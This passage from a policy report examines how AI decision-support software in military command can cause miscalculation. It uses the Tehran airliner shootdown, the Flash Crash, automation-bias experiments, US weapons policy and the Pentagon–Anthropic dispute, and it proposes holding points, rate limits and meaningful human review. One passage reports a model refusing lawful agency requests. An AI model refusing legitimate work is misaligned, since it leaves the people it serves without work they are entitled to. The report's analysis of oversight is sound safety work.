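- 06:14:39: With no reply, the operator fires.
- 06:15:09: The operator fires a second missile.

All 176 people on board died. An Iranian general said the operator had 10 seconds to decide, although by the published times, 43 seconds passed between classification and launch. According to Janes (2020), the coordination centre had cleared the flight for take-off minutes earlier, so it might have spotted the mistake if the message had got through.

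The operator's lack of time was only part of the problem. The launcher's direction system was 105 degrees out, which made the airliner seem to come from the direction of Iraq. Iran says this error arose when the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54, and that the unit then stayed on standby until 06:07. The Government of Canada team doubts this account and thinks the unit was probably operating straight after any such move. If so, the crew and its commanders had more than an hour, and four earlier departures, in which to notice the error, but it was still undiscovered when the decision to fire was made in seconds.

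Both investigations also illustrate Sagan's point about learning. Iran's report covered the missile unit's actions but left out the rest of the military's role. India had a financial reason to blame its officers instead of the missile, because it had just agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million.

### What the Flash Crash adds

The operator in Tehran was a person reacting to a screen, but when automated systems react to each other, events can move faster than anyone can follow. In the best-documented example, which comes from finance, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by about 9 percent on 6 May 2010 and recovered most of the loss, all in about 36 minutes.

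At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling 75,000 contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, according to *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020). The main buyers were high-frequency traders, whose computers can trade in a fraction of a second. These traders soon began selling the contracts to each other.

*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) models what happened next. The investor's program sold at a pace meant to make up about 9 percent of trading volume. If the market normally trades 1,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 90. If traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 5,000, the program sells 450 a minute, even though no new buyers have arrived. The extra selling causes more trading, which makes the program sell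 even faster.

The flash crash did not require a malfunction. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) reports that most other participants stopped trading automatically because the sudden fall triggered their risk limits. Each limit protected the participant using it, but together the limits left the market with fewer buyers.

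At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery, though it has an interest in saying so. But the investor's program kept selling until 2:51, and trading in individual shares broke down in a second crisis that began at about the same time as the pause. The New York Stock Exchange had not triggered its own pause.

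Something similar could happen in the strait. Suppose Arden's layer raises its fleet's readiness by one level whenever Belmar's does, and Belmar's layer responds to each rise by Arden with a rise of two levels. If each layer reacts within a minute, one false report could put both fleets on their highest alert before either government has met. If officers have to approve each step and take an hour to do it, both governments have time to ask what started the escalation.

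The analogy fails in several ways. An exchange can stop every buyer and seller of a contract at once, but nobody has that power over both Arden and Belmar. If Arden pauses alone, Belmar can use the time to attack. Low prices gave traders a reason to return after the pause, but an enemy may use a pause only to reload. Nobody can undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a trade that was clearly an error.

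Exchanges also get constant practice. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a current rule that pauses trading for two minutes when the price moves 3.5 percent within an hour outside American trading hours. The exchange can adjust such limits using years of market data, whereas Arden may face one serious crisis in a generation. The Flash Crash is good evidence that automated systems can amplify each other's reactions and that a short pause can help, but we can learn little from it about whether a pause would be safe when one side wants to do harm.

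### Holding points

A holding point stops the workflow until somebody meets a condition, such as calling the boats by radio. It is best placed just before a step that Arden can't undo.

Holding fire after an alarm is much more useful when the hold comes with a quick, specific check. In the testing section, the model raised about 59 alarms for every 1,000 boats in peacetime, and 50 of them were false. Suppose Arden holds fire for five minutes after each alarm, and that a radio call and a search for distress messages reveal a false alarm in three minutes on average. The hold then clears about 41 of the 50 harmless boats. Suppose it also lets the attackers hit the frigate in one of the nine real attacks. If the checks took 30 minutes on average, the same hold would clear only about 8 harmless boats, and the attackers would still hit the frigate in one of the nine attacks.

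The balance changes in wartime. If half of the 1,000 boats are attacking, the model raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones. The same hold then clears about 20 harmless boats but leads to 50 hits on the frigate. Engineers can supply these figures, but Arden's government has to decide how to weigh harm to a rescue crew against harm to its own sailors.

Crews may bypass a holding point that exists only as a written rule. Iran's missile crews had a standing order not to fire without permission, but the operator could fire anyway. An interlock would have prevented the launch, but it could also leave a crew defenceless if an enemy jammed the link to headquarters. Arden could use an interlock for firing first and let the captain release weapons locally against boats that are already shooting. The rules must also cover what happens when a request to fire gets no answer. If the request is to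 fire first, no answer should count as a refusal.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many actions of one kind the layer can pass on in a given time. If errors take 30 minutes on average to find, software that passes on one wrong order a minute will pass on about 30 before anyone notices. A limit of one order every ten minutes would reduce that to about three.

If Belmar attacks with 20 boats at once, Arden could lose the frigate under a limit of one engagement every ten minutes. If Belmar learned of the limit, it might plan its attack around it. Arden should therefore exempt defence against attacking boats and limit actions that widen the fight, such as adding new kinds of target or moving into new areas. It should also cap automatic rises in readiness, which would slow the kind of spiral described above.

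### Reversible first steps

The captain often has useful options that aren't final, such as turning the frigate away, calling the boats or sending a helicopter to look at them. If the label turns out to be wrong, Arden has lost only some time and fuel.

After the missile crossed the border in 2022, Pakistan grounded military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly put front-line bases on high alert. It could reverse both steps. Indian officers shut down their missile systems to prevent more launches. Iran, by contrast, kept most of its airspace open in 2020 while its missile crews waited for an American attack. Closing the airspace around Tehran would have inconvenienced many passengers, but it would have kept the airliner off the operator's screen.

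Reversible steps also take time, and a frigate that turns away may lose its best position to fight. Some steps look threatening to the adversary. Pakistan's high alert could have alarmed India, and Belmar's commanders might see the helicopter as the start of an attack. The layer should therefore show each option's likely effect on the adversary, and list quiet steps such as a radio call or a change of course before visible preparations to fight.

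### Separate settings for a crisis

A delay that is right in peacetime can be fatal in war, so Arden needs more than one delay setting. Once a crisis begins, it is better to speed up warning and self-defence but keep the delay before any action that widens the conflict. Removing every delay would be simpler, but mistakes are most likely to start a war during a crisis.

| Function | Peacetime | Crisis |
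|---|---|---|
| Show a new contact on the map | Immediately | Immediately |
| Alert the weapons crew | After an officer has checked the label | Immediately |
| Fire at boats that are already attacking | Captain decides | Captain decides |
| Fire first at boats nearby | Government approval | Government approval and confirmation from a separate source |
| Strike a target on the coast | Unavailable in the software | Government approval at least 30 minutes after the plan appears |

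The 30-minute delay in the last row is risky because a coastal radar could guide more attacks during that time. The frigate may be able to reduce the risk by withdrawing while it waits. If it can't, the government might shorten the delay, but it should do so in writing before anyone is under fire.

A named officer should choose the setting. If the AI layer could switch itself to crisis mode, a false alarm could lead it to tighten the links between warning, decision and action. The officer might switch too late, so headquarters needs clear signs of when to switch and regular practice in doing so. The crisis setting should also expire after a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours, unless somebody renews it.

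### Authority to pause

Nobody can write a limit for every fault in advance. Dulac and colleagues point out that shipbuilders provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink, and a pause can likewise protect against unforeseen faults. Under the approach drawn from high-reliability research, people close to the problem would have the power to use it. A junior officer who sees a supply ship on dry land on the map should be able to stop the layer from passing orders to weapons without first getting an admiral's approval. A more senior officer could then decide when to restart it.

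The pause should stop automatic orders but leave the map, the radios and the crew's manual control of weapons working. Otherwise it could blind the fleet or look like the start of an attack. It also has to apply to everything that depends on the faulty part, which the dependency map shows. If headquarters pauses its own software while the frigate's agents keep working from the same wrong record, Arden will repeat the mistake of 2010, when one exchange stopped and others kept trading.

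An enemy might try to trigger a pause just before it attacks, for example by feeding the layer obvious nonsense. Arden can limit the damage by making each pause as narrow as possible and training crews to fight without the paused functions. It should rehearse this with boats approaching and measure how long the crew takes to defend the ship by hand. If that takes longer than the boats need to arrive, the captain will be reluctant to use the pause, and Arden will have to fix the manual procedure before relying on it.

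## Choosing what to automate and what people must decide

A holding point helps only if the person deciding there can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Armed forces usually promise that such a person will be there. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes on its opening page Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, who wrote in March 2026, early in the war with Iran, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His promise covers the last decision before a strike, but several earlier decisions shape what the person making it sees.

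### Six stages, each with its own setting

For a frigate to fire, a person or a machine must find an object, identify it, interpret what it is doing, propose a response, approve it and carry it out. Arden can automate each stage to a different degree.

| Stage | A person does it | Software helps | Software does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A lookout scans the sea | Software highlights radar contacts | Software decides which vessels to show |
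| Identifying | A sailor checks a recognition guide | Software suggests the closest matches | Software writes "patrol boat" into the record |
| Interpreting | An analyst judges what the boats intend | A model drafts a hostile and an innocent explanation | A model labels the movement "attack formation" |
| Proposing | Staff write the options | A model adds to the staff's options | A model writes and ranks the options |
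| Approving | The captain decides | Software checks the choice against the government's limits | Software approves anything that meets preset rules |
| Executing | The crew aims and fires | Software aims and the crew fires | Software launches the weapon, which steers itself |

"Human in the loop" means that a person must act before the system can use force. It leaves the other steps largely unspecified. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as moving sensing, targeting and parts of judgement deeper into the system. A navy could therefore keep its promise that a person will approve any use of force while software does all the work leading up to that approval.

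The stages also differ in how easy they are to check. Testers can count wrong labels, but they can't score advice the same way. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that even the outcome may not show whether advice was good, since the best available plan may still fail and a plan based on a coincidence in the data may work.

High automation is therefore easiest to justify for finding and identifying. For interpreting and proposing, Arden could have staff write down their own explanation and options before they see the model's. Staff would then be less likely to all start from the model's first answer, and the model might still add a possibility they had missed.

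### What the approver never sees

Suppose the frigate's radar is tracking 60 vessels. The software shows the captain the four it rates most dangerous, labels them attackers and describes their course as a coordinated approach. It offers three responses, all of which involve firing, and the captain picks the mildest.

The captain made the final decision, but software selected the four boats, the label, the interpretation and the three options. The captain could have rejected them all, but nothing on the screen gave a reason to. The software had left out 56 vessels, including the sinking fishing boat that would have explained the situation.

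Captains have always depended on other people for these stages, but those people could question what they were passing on. When software does all of that work, the captain needs another way to hear objections.

The Maven Smart System (MSS) already supports most of the stages. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use it with a language model to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, worries that approval could become "a mere formality".

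### The tempo of the Iran campaign

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is roughly one target every 86 seconds on the first day and an average of about 340 a day over the whole period. The White House count that Klare cites includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

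Officials credit AI with much of this speed. Cooper said it had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said intelligence about threats now reaches a cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Neither claim comes with published measurements, and the two have different implications for miscalculation. Conley's example is a good argument for automation, because a pilot who hears about a missile battery 20 minutes sooner has more time to think. Cooper's claim leaves open whether the people approving strikes had less time.

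The strike rate can't settle that question. Many officers can review targets at once, and they may have vetted many of these before the war, since the United States had been compiling lists of fixed sites in Iran for decades. A target checked carefully in January would still count towards the first day's total. Nobody could have done such a check for mobile launchers that appeared during the war. The published totals don't separate the two groups. Early vetting also goes out of date, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

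A rough calculation suggests that careful review is possible even at this pace. If each target takes one officer 15 minutes (an invented figure), reviewing an average day's targets would take about 86 hours, or eight officers on 12-hour shifts. Reviewing the first day's targets would take 250 hours, or 21 officers. A targeting cell of about 20 people, like the one the Army used in its exercises, would have had no time for anything else that day. But a large headquarters could find 21 reviewers if its commander wanted them and was willing to let them delay the target list.

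Tempo can also change how much force a commander uses. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, notes that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them. Armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find or strike every target. He imagines a human team that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. With the AI system, the war is no longer limited by a lack of targets, so someone has to decide when to stop.

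Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not as an experimental finding, but it fits the strait well because a longer target list is more likely to include something Belmar would see an attack on as crossing a threshold, such as its coastal radar. Arden's government should therefore decide before the crisis starts what kinds of targets the software may propose, and how many. Shereshevsky's suggestions include presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, and allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He accepts that "high value" would be hard to define and that an enemy might respond by moving its forces in among civilians.

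### How many errors reviewers let through

The number of wrong recommendations that reviewers approve depends on three things:

recommendations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

If 1 percent of 13,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 90 percent of the 130 errors miss 13, and those who catch 50 percent miss 65. These rates are hypothetical, because the Pentagon has published neither Maven's error rate nor how often its reviewers catch mistakes.

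| Wrong recommendations | Reviewers catch | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (130) | 90 percent | 13 |
| 1 percent (130) | 50 percent | 65 |
| 0.5 percent (65) | 50 percent | About 33 |
| 0.2 percent (26) | 50 percent | 13 |

The third row shows how a better model can lead to a worse result. The model makes half as many errors as the one in the first row, but if reviewers relax and catch only half of them, more than twice as many get through. To offset the drop in vigilance, the model would have to make one-fifth as many errors as the one in the first row, as the last row shows.

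Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This isn't always true, since a model that is accurate enough will reduce the number of uncaught errors even if reviewers are careless. But a buyer who looks only at the model's error rate can't tell whether that number will rise or fall.

A second reviewing officer helps if the two work separately. If each independently misses half of the 130 errors, about 33 get past both, compared with 65 if the second officer trusts the first one's approval.

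Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If they reject 5 percent of the 12,870 correct ones, they discard about 640 valid targets. That may be acceptable during a bombing campaign, but a captain who dismisses one correct missile warning could lose the ship. Arden should therefore measure how often people reject correct recommendations as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

### What experiments have found

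In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

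People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people too confident. The pattern supports their interpretation, but changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

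Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, on the easier rounds, where careful participants could work out the right answer themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

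Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The figure is probably too high. They meant to include only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Because the advice was random, that should be about half of the cadets' easy AI trials, or roughly 260, but they counted 516, nearly all of them. Many of the apparent rejections may have come from cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

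They also found that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) as when they heard it was still being tested (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Arden could use this by showing a model's test record for the current conditions next to its recommendation.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger experiment that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real targeting. It used a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets. The 2,015 participants were Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral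 damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study.

The result is good evidence that officers do not automatically defer to machines, but weaker evidence that they catch a machine's mistakes. An officer could prefer human advice and still approve most of the bad targets that either source proposes. More information could also make officers more willing to accept recommendations, whether correct or wrong.

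In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 81 trainee officers in Australia play a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched short videos and decided whether to shoot a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object. Whether mock AI labels were correct, wrong or absent made no significant difference. The object mattered much more. In one set of clear videos, the estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94 percent for a rifle to 32 percent for an oddly shaped camera.

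These trainees could see the scene for themselves, which headquarters staff often can't do. The researchers blurred the videos for a second round to make the labels more useful, but only 27 people took part, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in 2023. Their views were cautious. They trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, and remained under some human control and international oversight. But the survey measured attitudes, and officers may behave differently at the end of a long shift.

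The experiments suggest that military training may protect people from blind trust, and that distrust deserves as much attention as blind trust. But the tasks were short, and none of the experiments tested officers who had spent several weeks watching a system be right 99 times out of 100. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Their own test measured only how often people follow wrong advice. It couldn't measure how often they miss something the machine did not flag, which some accounts say happened at Minab.

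Weak review can result from command decisions as well as individual bias. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to review each potential target from Lavender, a system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. If so, an experiment on individual operators would miss the cause, because the commanders had set the standard.

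### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Two cases that predate current AI show that people can trust a machine too much or too little. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The crews' established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made the problem worse.

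In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own wrong judgement.

A general rule to doubt the machine might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have made the mistake on the Vincennes more likely, and a rule to trust the machine has the opposite problem. Crews need a way to find out whether the machine or their own judgement is wrong. On Arden's frigate, the screen could show the captain the measurements behind a label, such as a boat's speed and course, along with any report that contradicts it. Someone outside the tense control room could also judge the situation separately. Neither precaution requires knowing in advance whether the person or the machine is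 wrong.

### What American policy covers

The main American policy on automation in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms with a remote or onboard crew. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

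Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Department of Defense's summary of its directive. They must also have performed well under realistic conditions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the directive calls for suitable training, doctrine and procedures. Senior officials must also review some proposed autonomous weapons.

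The Arms Control Association notes that the directive does not define "appropriate levels". Some flexibility is sensible, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles leaves less time for judgement than a planned strike on a building. But the terms are still in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

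For a shared layer, the bigger gap is that the directive is about weapons. Headquarters software that finds, ranks and proposes targets is not a weapon system if a person passes the order to a crew, so it appears to fall outside the directive's review process. Officials might thoroughly review a missile's guidance without reviewing the software that supplied its target. The directive also sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation and no limit on how many one officer may approve in an hour.

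The laws of war and the Pentagon's testing rules still apply to such software. A broader political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, also applies. It is not legally binding, but it urges states to train anyone who uses or approves military AI to understand its limits and to reduce automation bias. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, calls these systems a neglected source of military AI risk.

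Extending the directive to every decision-support tool would be excessive, since senior officials have no reason to review a program that searches policy documents. A narrower rule could cover any software that nominates targets or recommends the use of force, whether or not it is connected to a weapon. The rule would have to apply to individual functions rather than whole platforms, because staff can build new functions on platforms such as MSS without an engineer.

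### What meaningful review needs

Headquarters can give reviewers enough time to look at the evidence by limiting how many recommendations they receive. If Arden has eight reviewers who each work one 12-hour shift a day, and it allows 15 minutes for each target, they can review 384 targets a day. When the software produces 500, the other 116 should wait. Defence against an attack already under way should be exempt from this limit, as it is from Arden's other rate limits. Nuclear weapons need separate, stricter rules.

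Reviewers also need evidence from a source other than the software that made the recommendation, as the captain does before firing first. An explanation from the same model may help a reviewer understand the recommendation, but it can repeat the original mistake. Reviewers could also record a judgement before they see the label, as Arden's second analyst does. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely.

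Training has lagged behind the spread of MSS. The Army held a week of instruction for future Maven trainers that ended on 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). Instructors were developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, and the Army's staff college planned to add Maven to its main course for mid-career officers.

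Eight hours may be enough to learn the screens and menus, but it leaves little time to practise finding errors. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest a danger that a short course could take people from almost no knowledge of AI to the moderate level at which participants followed its advice most readily. Their study did not test any course, so the Army would have to find out. It could plant 20 wrong recommendations in an exercise before and after the training, and compare how many the officers catch. The exercise should also include surprising recommendations that are correct, so that officers don't learn to reject everything unusual.

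Trained reviewers still need the authority to refuse. An officer should be able to reject a target because the evidence is thin, without proving the software wrong. The screen should make "reject" and "ask for more evidence" as easy to choose as "approve". Commanders shouldn't rate reviewers by how many targets they clear, and anyone who overrules a refusal should have to sign the decision. Reviewers also need to be able to ask what the software left out, since the captain who saw four boats on the screen couldn't reject the omission of the fishing boat.

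Finally, Arden should record what reviewers do with each recommendation, including how long they spent, which evidence they opened and why they overrode the software. By itself, a low override rate could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers are approving everything. Suppose officers reject 4 of 1,000 recommendations, and a later check finds that 10 of the 1,000 were wrong. The officers caught at most 4 of those errors, and fewer if some of the rejected targets were valid. The later check should therefore cover a random sample of approvals as well as every override. The staff who carry it out should work separately from the officers who made the decisions. Officers should not be penalized for overrides that were made in good faith but turn out to be mistaken, because they would soon stop overriding the software.

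## Planning for the loss of a model, supplier or data centre

Reviewers can override a bad recommendation only while the software is running. In a calm week, an outage delays Arden's work. If the software fails while Belmar's patrol boats are approaching, Arden's commanders lose the information they need to tell a rescue from an attack, and they may suspect that Belmar caused the outage. They may also feel they have to act before they lose their radios and missiles too.

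Belmar may think the layer is worth striking early. In the earlier bargaining example, control of the strait was worth 100 points and a war cost each side 10. Suppose each fleet depends on a single data centre, and whoever destroys the other's first has a 65 percent chance of winning. Each side then expects 55 points from attacking first, after the cost of war, so neither will accept less, and no split of 100 points can satisfy both. If good fallbacks cut the first striker's chance to 55 percent, each side expects only 45 points, and any deal that gives Arden between 45 and 55 is better for both than attacking. A fallback can therefore make war less likely even if Arden never uses it, provided Belmar believes it works.

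### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

An armed force can also lose a model without enemy action, as the Pentagon did in 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the US government's classified networks. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing its use on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

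The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons. The company thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

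The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits beyond those in the law. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that it was often unclear what the two restrictions covered, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses or have Claude unexpectedly block some. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time for permission to make an exception.

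The Pentagon's concern is serious for crisis planning, because a captain with 15 minutes to decide can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But a supplier's warning that its model is unreliable at a task is useful evidence, whoever makes the final decision.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out.

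Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

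On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling threatened all defence contractors. On the other side, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case.

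### Whether a supplier can switch a model off

The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The evidence before Lin's court was that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after the Pentagon had installed it, or see what military users typed. The two restrictions were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

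A model can still refuse a request because of its training, even without outside interference. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the government to resolve the problem. Arden should therefore test how often each model refuses lawful requests, including requests in the middle of a long task. Finding refusals in exercises would let engineers fix them before a crisis, when an unexpected refusal could look like sabotage.

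In the American case, the customer cut off the supplier. Some civilian agencies blocked Claude on the day of the ban. The health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" three days later, which was late to start that work. The war with Iran began the day after the ban. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war*, two sources said that the military used Claude in the opening attack and kept using it afterwards. It could do so because there was a phase-out period. If the Pentagon had cut Claude off as fast as those civilian agencies did, it would have lost the main language model on its classified networks the day before the war began.

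### The slow move to other models

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that installing a replacement for Claude was simple. But the new model still had to pass security reviews, and engineers had to disconnect Claude from each tool separately. Lauren Kahn also worried about automation bias in the early weeks, because staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

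The Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days of 5 March, a deadline of 1 September. By 20 March the Marine Corps had ruled out using Claude in Maven, according to *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton). On 10 September Michael said that the migration was about 90 percent complete and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools.

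The whole change took about seven months, even though the supplier co-operated and the model kept working throughout. A crisis in the strait might last only a week, so Arden can't wait until the first model is gone before finding a replacement.

### Dependence on one supplier

Michael said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and called this a mistake regardless of the dispute. His main worry was that a single model might fall behind its rivals. For a shared layer, supplier concentration is the greater danger. When many functions depend on one company, a single event such as a lawsuit, bankruptcy, security breach or government order can stop them all.

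Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, but he gave no error rates. Having two suppliers reduces the Pentagon's dependence on any one AI company. But both models reach Maven's users through Palantir's platform, so a failure there could cut off both. Arden should count suppliers separately at each level, including the models, the platform, the cloud and the network.

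Suppliers may also object to the same uses. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Scientific American reported that OpenAI initially accepted the demand for full flexibility, but added surveillance guardrails after a backlash from staff and the public. A second supplier is therefore a poor fallback for any use that the first refuses on principle, unless its contract already allows that use.

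Arden's contracts could require six months' notice before a supplier withdraws, and let Arden keep running the installed model during that time. Its government should accept a similar limit on removing suppliers. If a minister wants to remove one during a crisis, the removal could wait until the replacement has passed its tests, unless there is evidence of sabotage.

### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

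On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Banks and payment companies were among the customers that lost service.

Cloud companies divide a region into zones, each with its own buildings and power, so that customers' systems can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they relied on the other two. Engineers usually plan for zones to fail by chance, but an enemy can attack several on the same day.

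These were commercial sites, and public accounts do not establish that their loss affected American operations. Iranian media linked the attack in Bahrain to such centres' support for enemy forces. If Arden runs its layer in a commercial data centre, Belmar may treat the building as a military target even though hospitals and banks also use it. Arden might regard a strike on it as an attack on its civilians. Moving the military work to separate buildings would make that misunderstanding less likely, but it would cost more and make the military sites easier to identify.

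### Outages without an enemy

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update reached so many computers because CrowdStrike sent it to every customer at once. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

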